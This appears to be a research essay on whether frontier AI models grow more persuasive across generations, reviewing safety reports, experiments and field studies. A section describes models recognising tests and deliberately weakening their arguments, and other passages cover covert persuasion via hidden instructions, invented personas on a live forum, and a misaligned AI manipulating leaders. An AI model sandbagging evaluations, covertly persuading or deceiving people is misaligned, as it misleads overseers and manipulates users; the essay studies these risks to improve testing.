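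Google DeepMind acknowledges that the newer model excels at coding and working as an agent, but argues that its performance has not materially increased in the areas the company's safety framework covers. This may be right, because being better at software engineering does not necessarily make a model more persuasive. The company checked this for cybersecurity by running additional tests on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the model card does not describe a similar check for manipulation.

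General benchmarks could also miss an increase in persuasiveness. Google DeepMind decides whether a model needs further safety tests by evaluating areas such as general capability, model behaviour, coding, languages and reasoning. But new post-training seems to have made GPT-4o more persuasive, and it could do the same for a Flash model without a jump in its general abilities. A small experiment with people, or at least an automated comparison with the last model tested on people, would show more directly whether a new model needs a full persuasion evaluation.

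Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the company evaluated Gemini 3.7 Flash itself under the April 2026 version of the Frontier Safety Framework. It found that the model did not reach any critical level or any "tracked" level, a category the framework lists alongside the critical ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash then replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reference for the next Flash model. To connect the two references, Google DeepMind would need to compare them in the same experiment. Without that comparison, readers know that both models are below the threshold, but not how much closer to it the newer one is.

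### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers harmful manipulation on pages 40 to 54, compared with about three pages in the Gemini 3 Pro report. The assessment against the critical capability level starts on page 41, and pages 52 to 54 cover elicitation, independent external testing and the conclusions.

The best comparison for Gemini 4 Argon would include both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the most recent model tested on people. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the earliest model in the published series, so using it as a fixed reference could reveal a gain built up over several releases.

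## What larger comparisons between models have found

Readers unsure how to interpret one null result can compare it with studies of other models. Several of these studies are far larger than Google DeepMind's experiment, but they rarely test successive models from one developer on the same pool of people. Most vary something else, such as model size, or compare AI with human persuaders. It therefore helps to check whether a study could have detected a change between generations before using it.

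### Three generations of Claude

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) compared five Anthropic models in a study of 3,832 people. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and rated it again. The 56 claims covered subjects on which few people have firm views, such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. Each model wrote arguments from the same four prompts, and Anthropic averaged the results.

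Within each size class, newer models scored higher. Claude 3 Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2 among the small models, while Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2 and Claude 2 beat Claude 1.3 among the large ones. The ordering alone is fairly weak evidence. If all five models were equally persuasive, the two small ones would still finish in this order half the time and the three large ones a sixth of the time, so chance would produce the whole pattern one time in twelve.

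The experiment was probably sensitive enough to measure differences between models as well as rank them. Three people rated each argument, which makes 672 ratings per model if each model wrote one argument per claim and prompt. Most people moved by 0 or 1 point, so a standard deviation of about 1 point is plausible. If the ratings are independent, the minimum detectable effect between two models is about 0.15 points, or 2.5% of the range of the 1-to-7 scale.

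Anthropic ran significance tests between every pair of models, but the main text reports only the comparisons with human writers. The human arguments scored highest, and Claude 3 Opus did not differ significantly from them. The writers were not experts, although the most persuasive earned a bonus. The error bars in Anthropic's chart extend one standard error each way, so readers comparing generations by eye need to roughly double them to get 95% intervals.

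This design suits the question well because it tested every generation with the same claims, prompts and pool of volunteers. Its main limitation is that people read a single message and could not reply. Averaging across the four prompts could also understate a gain that appears with only some of them. If a new model improved by 4 points with one prompt and not at all with the other three, its average would rise by only 1 point.

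### Model size and single messages

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also studied single messages, but varied the size of the model. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues and recruited 25,982 people. Most of them read one message before giving their opinion, while a control group read nothing.

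Messages from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The researchers then fitted a curve in which persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model:

difference in effect = 1.26 × ln(larger size/smaller size)

Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points, and making it ten times larger adds 2.9 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3). Going from 70 billion parameters to 700 billion adds no more than going from 7 billion to 70 billion, but takes ten times as many extra parameters, so returns diminish.

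The curve does not show a ceiling, however. It predicts a gain of 2.9 points, half the average effect, for every further tenfold increase in model size. The researchers base their case for a ceiling on a separate analysis of why larger models did better. They scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for its assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 hardly persuaded anyone. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict it either. The best models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, already had perfect scores, which greater size could not improve.

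This explanation is plausible for the small models, some of which could barely write a coherent paragraph, but it is less convincing as a forecast. The researchers had not preregistered the analysis, and size and coherence rise together, so their effects are hard to separate with only 24 models. A score on which every frontier model gets full marks also can't explain differences between those models, since one could still find better arguments than another.

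The curve is much better evidence than the comparisons between individual models because it uses all 24 models at once, just as a trend fitted over several generations is better evidence than a series of separate tests. Claude 3 Opus, for example, was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model with only 7 billion parameters. If the researchers split their participants equally, about 1,000 people read messages from each model. Assuming a standard deviation of 27 points, and allowing for the variation they found between messages, the minimum detectable effect between two models was about 4 points.

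Hackenburg and colleagues could not measure the effects of most changes between model releases. To isolate the effect of size, they gave all the open models the same further training on about 10,000 examples, but developers usually change that training between generations. The two commercial models came from different companies, so the researchers could not use them to measure how either company's models had changed.

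### Seven frontier models in conversation

Chen and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons to use recent models in live conversation. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants in total and covered two American policies, a $15 minimum wage and cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. They measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards and compared it with the share who held that position among people who saw an unrelated video or a blank page.

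In an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 participants, every chatbot argued either for the tuition policy or against the wage rise, regardless of what the participant already thought. The table gives effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| August 2025 | For the tuition policy | Against the wage rise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 (19.8–25.1) | 15.9 (13.6–18.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 (18.4–23.3) | 14.1 (11.8–16.4) |
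| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (16.4–21.6) | 11.7 (9.5–13.9) |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 (16.2–21.4) | 12.7 (10.6–14.8) |
| Campaign advert | 13.5 (11.0–16.0) | 5.9 (4.4–7.5), from an earlier study |

All four models were more persuasive than the adverts. The comparison is realistic, since campaigns run short adverts, but the chatbots had more time. The tuition advert lasted 43 seconds, while a conversation could last more than eight minutes and typically included about 600 words from the chatbot. The result shows that a conversation persuades people more than an advert does, but it is weaker evidence of how well the chatbot argues.

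In November, the researchers tested three newer models and retested Grok 4, with 6,157 participants. This time the chatbot always argued against the participant's view.

| November 2025 | For tuition | Against tuition | For the wage rise | Against the wage rise | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 (26.9–35.9) | 7.1 (2.5–11.7) | 20.1 (12.5–27.7) | 16.2 (13.2–19.2) | 18.7 (8.7–28.6) |
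| GPT-5 | 22.5 (18.0–27.0) | 9.1 (4.6–13.6) | 17.5 (10.1–24.9) | 14.0 (11.0–17.0) | 15.6 (9.9–21.3) |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 (20.8–29.6) | 5.2 (0.5–9.8) | 15.2 (7.6–22.8) | 13.4 (10.4–16.3) | 14.7 (6.5–23.0) |
| Grok 4 | 19.1 (14.8–23.5) | 4.9 (0.3–9.5) | 13.3 (6.3–20.4) | 10.2 (7.2–13.3) | 11.8 (5.9–17.8) |

Claude was ahead on most measures and Grok was last on nearly all of them. The combined intervals overlap, but Grok 4 came last on all four positions in November, which makes the ranking more convincing.

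The researchers found larger effects when models argued for a policy than when they argued against it. But different people heard each side, so it is unclear whether the models argued one side better or whether opponents of these policies were easier to persuade.

### The same prompt helped Claude and hurt GPT

Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half used the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. That prompt gave no advantage here on average, but its effect differed greatly between models.

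| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the November models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The November estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points, but GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt in the more precise August experiment.

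With the information prompt, the figures were 12.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.0 for GPT-5, so a tester who used only that prompt might have reported no improvement. With the plain prompt, they were 17.1 for GPT-4.1 and 20.4 for GPT-5. The audiences differed, so these figures don't truly measure the gain between generations, but they show that the choice of prompt can determine whether a new model looks better or worse.

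To find out why, Chen and colleagues had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 stood out for calls to action, such as urging people to phone their state representative. People changed their opinions more in conversations with more of these calls, while citing sources and numbers was almost unrelated to opinion change. This is only a correlation. A chatbot may well wait until someone is starting to agree before suggesting a phone call, in which case the persuasion leads to the call to action.

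### Comparing two versions from one developer

Chen and colleagues never tested two versions from the same developer in the same experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 was in the August experiment and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the November one, and the GPT and Gemini models were split the same way. Any difference between the two results could therefore come from the change of audience as well as the change of model. On tuition, the August audience included people who already agreed with the chatbots and could not be won over, while the November audience was all opponents.

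Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it can serve as a rough reference model. On immigration, its effect when it argued for the tuition policy was 18.8 points in August and 19.1 in November. Its overall effect on immigration seemed to fall, but the November figure combined both sides of the issue.

The next table divides each model's effect by Grok 4's in the same experiment, using only the two positions that appeared in both experiments. The ratios are rough calculations from the published figures, not the researchers' own results. The last column divides the November ratio by the August one and averages the results for the two policies on a logarithmic scale.

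| Older and newer model | Tuition, relative to Grok 4 | Minimum wage, relative to Grok 4 | Newer model's effect relative to the older one's (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | 1.19, then 1.64 | 1.25, then 1.59 | 1.32 (1.01–1.73) |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 1.01, then 1.18 | 0.92, then 1.37 | 1.32 (0.99–1.76) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 | 1.11, then 1.32 | 1.11, then 1.31 | 1.19 (0.90–1.57) |

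All three developers' newer models seem to have gained on Grok 4, but the gains are not independent evidence because all three are measured against Grok 4. If Grok 4's November result was 10% too low by chance, which is about one standard error, all three gains would look about 11% too large. The ratios also correct for the change of audience only if it altered every model's effect in the same proportion. The Gemini row is harder to interpret because Flash is Google's smaller and cheaper line.

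The Gemini row is compatible with both no gain and a gain of more than 50%, so it gives no strong reason to trust or reject Google DeepMind's null result. Rerunning the old models in November would have been far more informative. Judging by the standard errors in August, an experiment of that size could detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage points between two models, averaged over the two policies.

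### From level with adverts to ahead of them

Chen and colleagues concluded that recent gains in general ability had made models substantially more persuasive. They based this partly on a comparison with their group's earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). An older Claude model in that study did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from human campaign material, while the newer models were clearly more persuasive than the adverts.

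The comparison between the two studies sets a significant result against a non-significant one instead of estimating how much the chatbots' lead over the adverts grew. In the earlier study, the minimum-wage advert had an effect of 9.7 points, with a standard error of 1.6. If the chatbot's effect was estimated about as precisely, the study needed a gap of roughly 6 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The newer models' average lead over the adverts was 6.8 points on tuition and 7.7 on the minimum wage. If the older chatbot had been 4 or 5 points ahead, the earlier study would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

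The increase may still be real, because the earlier study would probably have detected a lead as large as the one the newer models showed.

### What twelve estimates can show

Pooling studies is the usual way to overcome small samples. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 12 estimates comparing AI with human persuaders or human-written messages, drawn from seven publications with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 27 points, that is about half a point, with an interval from about −1.3 to 2.5.

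The researchers estimated that 76% of the variation between results reflected true differences instead of chance. The AI did better in some studies and humans did better in others, so an average near zero does not mean that they were equally persuasive in every setting.

Hölbling and colleagues also compared model families. In a simple comparison, results for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were 0.06 standard deviations below those for GPT-4 models, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.12. That width implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.26 standard deviations, or 7 points on the same opinion scale, which is twice the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o in the Science study.

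When the researchers took the topic and the format into account, the older GPT models came out ahead of GPT-4 by 0.22 standard deviations. This probably says more about the data than about the models:

| Models | Estimates | Format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 5 | All single messages |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 2 single messages on health, 2 conversations on politics |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | 3 | All conversations |

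Newer models mostly held conversations and older ones mostly wrote single messages, so the effect of the model is hard to separate from the effect of the format. Only the GPT-4 estimates include both formats, and in those the topic changes along with the format. The combined analysis fits six parameters to 12 estimates. It accounts for 82% of the variation between studies, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted to the quirks of a few studies.

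They also added the studies one at a time in date order. The average slightly favoured humans at first, then moved towards zero with the later studies. They note that this could reflect the newer studies' use of conversation and personalisation. The human comparison also changed, from propaganda articles to debate opponents to paid quiz partners, so the AI's relative score could rise because the humans it was compared with were less persuasive.

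Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, nevertheless combines the meta-analysis with later studies and sees "a clear trajectory" from matching ordinary people to beating the best human persuaders. The direction may be right, and the AI's win over champion debaters is strong evidence of what current models can do. But the win does not show how much models have improved, because nobody tested the older models against the same debaters.

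### Persuasiveness and computing power

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that persuasiveness increases with scale. Its persuasion chart plots ability against the computing power used in initial training, whereas several of its other charts use the model's release date. The chart therefore shows that models trained with more computing power tend to persuade better, but not how much the newest models improved on their predecessors.

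The chart appears to use the same data as the Science study, so it doesn't independently confirm that study's findings either. The institute also says that developers' own chatbots become more persuasive with scale, but the interval around the Science study's estimate of that gain included zero.

The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that the institute has run dozens of studies over two years, with more than 80,000 participants in total. That much data could reveal a trend across model generations if enough of the studies share a reference model.

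### Steady growth or irregular jumps

These results fit two accounts of how persuasiveness changes. The first is that it rises slowly as models become more capable in general. The gains across Claude generations, the increase in persuasiveness with model size for single messages, and the gain from computing power support this account. The second is that persuasiveness depends mainly on post-training and prompting. The evidence includes the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o of similar size, and GPT-5's move from first place to last when the prompt changed.

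Grok 4's results are hard to explain under the first account. When xAI released the model in July 2025, the company reported a score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. A month later, Grok 4 was among the least persuasive models in Chen and colleagues' experiment. General ability might still matter on average, but the more capable models in this experiment were not always the more persuasive ones.

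The second account seems better supported for recent chatbots, though the two are hard to separate because post-training also makes models better at reasoning and following instructions. A new version may therefore improve in general ability and persuasiveness at the same time. Models may also need a minimum scale to be persuasive, since a model that cannot stay on topic will not persuade anyone however it is prompted.

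The two accounts predict different results for a new release. If the first is right and the new model used ten times as much computing power, the Science study's overall estimate suggests a gain of about 1.6 points. If the second is right, the model could gain 3.5 points, stay the same, or get worse, and its scores on general benchmarks would be a poor guide to which of these to expect. With 210 people per model and a standard deviation of 20 points, a test would fail to detect a 1.6-point gain 87% of the time and a 3.5-point gain 57% of the time. A null result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely after the smaller gain as after the larger one, which makes it weak evidence about which account is right.

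Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, finds it "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive AI is now, or was even three months ago. To compare model generations better, an experiment could test the current and previous models from three developers at the same time, on many topics, with both of Chen and colleagues' prompts. Detecting a 2-point gain for each developer would take about 1,600 people per model, or 9,400 in total, about half as many as Chen and colleagues recruited. If each model's participants were split between the two prompts, researchers could still detect a gain of about 2.8 points with either prompt alone.

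## What a flat score can miss

Suppose a developer compares its old and new models with 1,700 people each, elicits the best performance from both, and finds no difference. The two may well be equally persuasive in a ten-minute conversation. But the new model could have improved by more than the scale can show, or in something the experiment held fixed, such as whom the model talks to and how often.

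### Ceilings in the scale and in people

Ceiling effects are easiest to see on the opinion scale. Suppose half the participants start at 40 out of 100 and half at 85. The old model can move anyone by 15 points, and the new one can move anyone by 21 if there is room. The new model moves the first half by 21 points but the second half by only 15, because the scale ends at 100, so the measured average gain over the old model is 3 points instead of 6.

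Testers should suspect this problem if many participants finish at the end of the scale. They can check by comparing the models only among people who started with plenty of room to move. This keeps the benefit of random assignment, because everyone gave their starting opinion before the conversation. With 200 people per model and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 3-point gain in the full sample is 1.5 standard errors from zero. Dropping the half of the sample who started at 85 raises the standard error from 2.0 to 2.8 points, but it also raises the gain to 6 points, which is 2.1 standard errors from zero.

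There may also be a limit to how far people will move, wherever they start. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* mentions influential theories of communication that imply one. A likely sign of such a limit is that better prompts and longer conversations stop increasing persuasion while most people are still in the middle of the scale. Current models don't seem to have reached that point. In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. A better persuader could have won over some of the other 52%.

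Time may be a tighter limit. The AI's replies in that study came to about 1,900 words over an average of 6.5 exchanges. Reading them takes about eight minutes at a typical speed of 240 words a minute, and half of all conversations ended within 14 minutes, so a model could not have said much more in the time. Testers can check this by randomly assigning participants to sessions of 10 or 30 minutes. If the new model leads only in the longer sessions, the short ones were too short to show its advantage.

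### Controls that the test ought to detect

Positive controls, meaning models with a known gap in persuasiveness, can help testers tell whether a ceiling is hiding a gain. The easiest control is a deliberately weakened model. Hackenburg and colleagues built one for another purpose when they limited an AI to short replies written at human speed. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5), so their experiment could detect a loss of that size.

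But a ceiling hides only gains. If most people finish near the top of the scale, a test could register a weaker model and still miss a stronger one. Testers therefore also need a strengthened version, such as the new model with a better prompt or with a reward model choosing among its drafts. They should first confirm, on a topic where people have plenty of room to move, that the change makes the model more persuasive, because a prompt can backfire, as the facts-and-evidence prompt did for GPT-5 in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

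| Weakened version scores lower | Strengthened version scores higher | How to read a flat result for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Any gain is probably small, within the limits of the interval |
| Yes | No | The test may have a ceiling, so repeat it on harder topics |
| No | Yes | The weakening may have been too mild, so repeat it with a stronger one |
| No | No | The test is too insensitive to support a conclusion |

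The known gap should be about as large as the gain that matters. A test that detects a control that is 10 points worse may still miss a 2-point improvement. Testers also need more statistical power than usual for controls, because missing one casts doubt on the whole study. For a 95% chance of detecting the gap, they need about 590 people per group if it is 4.2 points and about 2,600 if it is 2 points.

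### Price, language and confidence

Persuasion experiments measure the effect of one conversation, so they give a new model no credit for being cheaper. How much the price matters depends on what it costs to reach people:

cost per person persuaded = (cost of reaching someone + cost of the conversation) / share of people persuaded

Suppose the old model persuades 8% of the people it talks to, and each conversation costs 10 cents. The new model also persuades 8%, but each conversation costs 1 cent.

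| Who uses the model | Cost of reaching someone | Cost per person persuaded, old model | Cost per person persuaded, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign that pays for advertising | $5 | $64 | $63 |
| An operator of fake accounts | 1 cent | $1.38 | $0.25 |

The price cut hardly matters to the campaign but lets the operator of fake accounts persuade more than five times as many people for the same money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates that in real campaigns, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods (cited in Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). Safety reports could publish the cost of a thousand conversations next to the size of the effect, so that readers can calculate the cost per persuaded person for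 the users who worry them.

An experiment run only in English can't show whether a model's persuasiveness in Hindi or Polish has caught up with its English. If a new model has improved much more in other languages than in English on general benchmarks, testers should repeat the experiment in those languages, with native speakers and topics from the speakers' own countries. They also need to test the old model in that experiment to know whether the result is new.

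An opinion scale can also miss changes in how firmly people hold a view. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. They found that the conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that the AI could make views stronger. Someone who stays at 70 on the scale but feels much less sure may be easier to persuade later. One extra question about confidence would detect this change.

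### Effects that last or build up over weeks

Two models can have the same effect after ten minutes and very different effects after a month. *Talk2AI* (2026), which presents a collection of repeated conversations between people and chatbots, criticises the field for treating attitude change as a single end point. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a short conversation changed people's moral judgements for at least two weeks.

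Much less of the persuasive effect remains after longer periods. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants a median of ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, not distinguishable from zero.

Suppose a new model had the same immediate effect but twice as much of it lasted, leaving 3.8 points instead of 1.9. To detect the difference, testers would need about 1,700 people per model to answer the follow-up, which means starting with about 2,500 per model at that study's 69% return rate. A follow-up after a month would be more practical because the remaining effects would probably be larger.

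A single-session test can't detect persuasion that builds over repeated conversations. A model with a long memory might win someone's trust over several weeks before it argues for anything. If a release adds memory or makes the model more of a companion, testers should have participants use both the new model and the previous one for several weeks and measure their opinions at the end.

### Agents that choose whom to approach, when, and with what request

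Experiments that assign people to models at random don't measure how well a model chooses its targets. Suppose one person in ten would move by 20 points if a chatbot approached them, and the rest would not move at all. A model that talks to people at random moves them by 2 points on average. A new model working as an agent uses people's public posts to choose its targets, and half the people it picks are persuadable, so it moves them by 10 points on average. In an ordinary experiment, where the model doesn't choose whom it talks to, both models score 2 points.

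Testers can measure this skill by giving each model its own random pool of volunteers and asking it to pick the 400 it would most like to approach. The software then lets the model contact a random 200 and leaves the other 200 alone. The difference between the two halves is the model's effect on the people it chose. With a standard deviation of 20 points, this design has about an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point difference between the models. Comparing the whole pools instead would take about 9,800 people per model, because if each model approached a tenth of its pool, the pool averages would differ by only 0.8 points.

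Because persuasion effects fade, an agent may influence a vote several times as much by talking to someone the day before it as by having the same conversation ten months earlier. Testers could let the agent choose the day of its one conversation and measure everyone's opinion on the same fixed date.

An experiment that assigns the model a position, such as one on the minimum wage, also can't measure how well the model chooses what to ask for. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interests and also benefits the persuader, and that AI could become superhumanly good at finding such deals. Testers could instead give the model a goal and several possible requests that would advance it, and count how often people agree to at least one.

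### Models that recognise a test

A new model may argue less forcefully because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose the old model has an effect of 12 points and never recognises a test. The new model has an effect of 14 points when it doesn't recognise a test, but it recognises 30% of the conversations as tests and is half as persuasive in those. Its measured effect is 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 7 = 11.9 points, which looks like no change. Unlike a refusal, a weakened argument leaves no obvious sign in the transcript.

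Sometimes the model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down, so testers should also vary the clues that suggest one. They can run the same conversations with a prompt that looks like an experiment and with one copied from a real campaign or customer service system, then compare the persuasive effects. To test this method, they can tell the old model to hold back whenever a conversation looks like an experiment and see whether the comparison reveals that it is holding back.

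A comparison by Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, suggests how much realism can matter, though probably not because the model recognised a test. In OpenAI's test, graders put GPT-4o's replies to posts from the forum r/ChangeMyView at about the 78th percentile of human replies. When researchers from Zurich covertly ran GPT-4o accounts on the live forum, they reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. The two figures measure different things, and the live accounts invented personal histories, including that of a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would also lie. The experiment was also unethical, so other testers shouldn't copy it, but they can let a model lie to volunteers who have agreed to join a study and will be properly debriefed.

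### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these checks still rely on paid volunteers who agree to consider the model's arguments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

Researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and image features, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It could do so once per conversation, briefly, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation with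 a chatbot that openly argued against their view, and everyone else chatted about autumn.

| Outcome (95% interval) | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three opinion questions | 0.034 standard deviations (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for a $1,500 monthly payment, treated as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

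The 1- and 21-point figures are the easiest to understand, but the researchers chose the measure behind them after the experiment, and the 1-point effect is not statistically significant. On a more precise measure, the average of three questions, the covert effect was significant in the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), and the effect of the open conversation was about ten times as large.

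The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. The subject appeared in only 3.4% of its conversations, even though the researchers chose it because it fits naturally into talk about jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study.

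Missed exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the chance of seeing the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people it reached, which is still a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert messages were shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income compared with 212 in the open chat. Their effects had also had longer to fade. Among people whose chats had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations, though the researchers didn't assign that timing at random.

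The comparison also favors the open conversation because participants answered the questions immediately afterward. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but did not run it. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the AI's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, 0.36 standard deviations would become about 0.05 after ten months, which is close to the covert chatbot's effect, and a covert campaign can also continue over time.

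Velez and colleagues included positive controls, which make a broken chatbot an unlikely explanation for the small effect. During the first four weeks, they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a similar hidden instruction to be positive about it. These conversations moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.10 three weeks later. In a separate test on Prolific, open conversations about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, the platform's two models. But DeepSeek was the default, and only 28% of people ever switched to Claude during the eight weeks, so the experiment mostly tested the less persuasive model.

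The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as the other groups, so it is unclear whether they would actually have stopped using it.

The researchers list limitations that could make their result an overestimate or an underestimate. Few people have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably made persuasion easier. But a determined company could have the model argue more forcefully, or train it to persuade instead of only adding an instruction.

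A field experiment like this is a poor way to compare model generations. If a new model were 30% more persuasive, and its covert effect rose in proportion, the effect would go from 0.034 to 0.044 standard deviations. Detecting that difference would take more than 60,000 people. Field experiments are better used to measure how often people encounter persuasion, and laboratory experiments to measure how it affects them.

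### Large effects in the laboratory, small ones outside

The exposure problem is even greater for campaigns that have to start the conversation. Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters targeted by one campaign's chatbots in the 2026 US midterm elections replied. At that rate, 170 of 10,000 voters would reply, and a chatbot that persuaded a tenth of them would change 17 minds. A model that was 30% more persuasive would change 22, while one that got twice as many replies would change 34. Standard experiments measure persuasiveness but not reply rates. Testers could measure reply rates by having each model send a first message to volunteers who have agreed to receive messages but earn nothing for replying.

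*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) studies whether people see political outreach by AI as legitimate. That perception may affect whether they take part at all.

Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. He attributes this to experiments being "easy-mode persuasion", in which volunteers give the AI their attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

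The election result is weaker evidence than it looks because it is a null result with no stated minimum detectable effect. A four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point swing caused by AI. Adverts also differ from the conversations that the experiments tested. OpenAI's report covers only operations it caught, so it may miss successful covert ones. The 1.7% reply rate is better evidence, although it comes from a single campaign.

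Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. But the cost estimate he cites counts against the strongest version of this argument, because it includes the cost of reaching people and the chatbot is still 25–52% cheaper than traditional campaigning. Attention is also less of an obstacle when people come to the chatbot themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence, but they point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

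Linch shares much of the sceptics' view of the present. In October 2026, Linch put AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional, giving more weight to its modest impact on the world than to the experiments. But the December essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), argues that AI could soon be much better than the best human persuaders. It defines persuasion broadly enough to include long relationships, mass movements and changing what people think others believe. For example, a general who wrongly believes that all the others support a coup may join it without any debate about policy.

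*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a reason why attention may stop being a limit. A powerful AI would deal with people in many ways, so it would already have a leader's attention. It could tell the leader that a longtime adviser was secretly working against them, and attach evidence. The post says such an AI probably couldn't convince people of absurdities like 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to.

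These are forecasts, and Linch's broad definition makes the claim hard to test because it includes movement-building, which nobody has a good way to measure. Since writing most of the essay, Linch has come to think superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. The closest experiment so far, by Velez and colleagues, found a small effect. They tested an assistant that people used every week, and users noticed even its restrained attempts to persuade them. But the experiment lasted four weeks, which is a short time to build trust, and it tested persuasion about basic income, which is very different from advice about a colleague.

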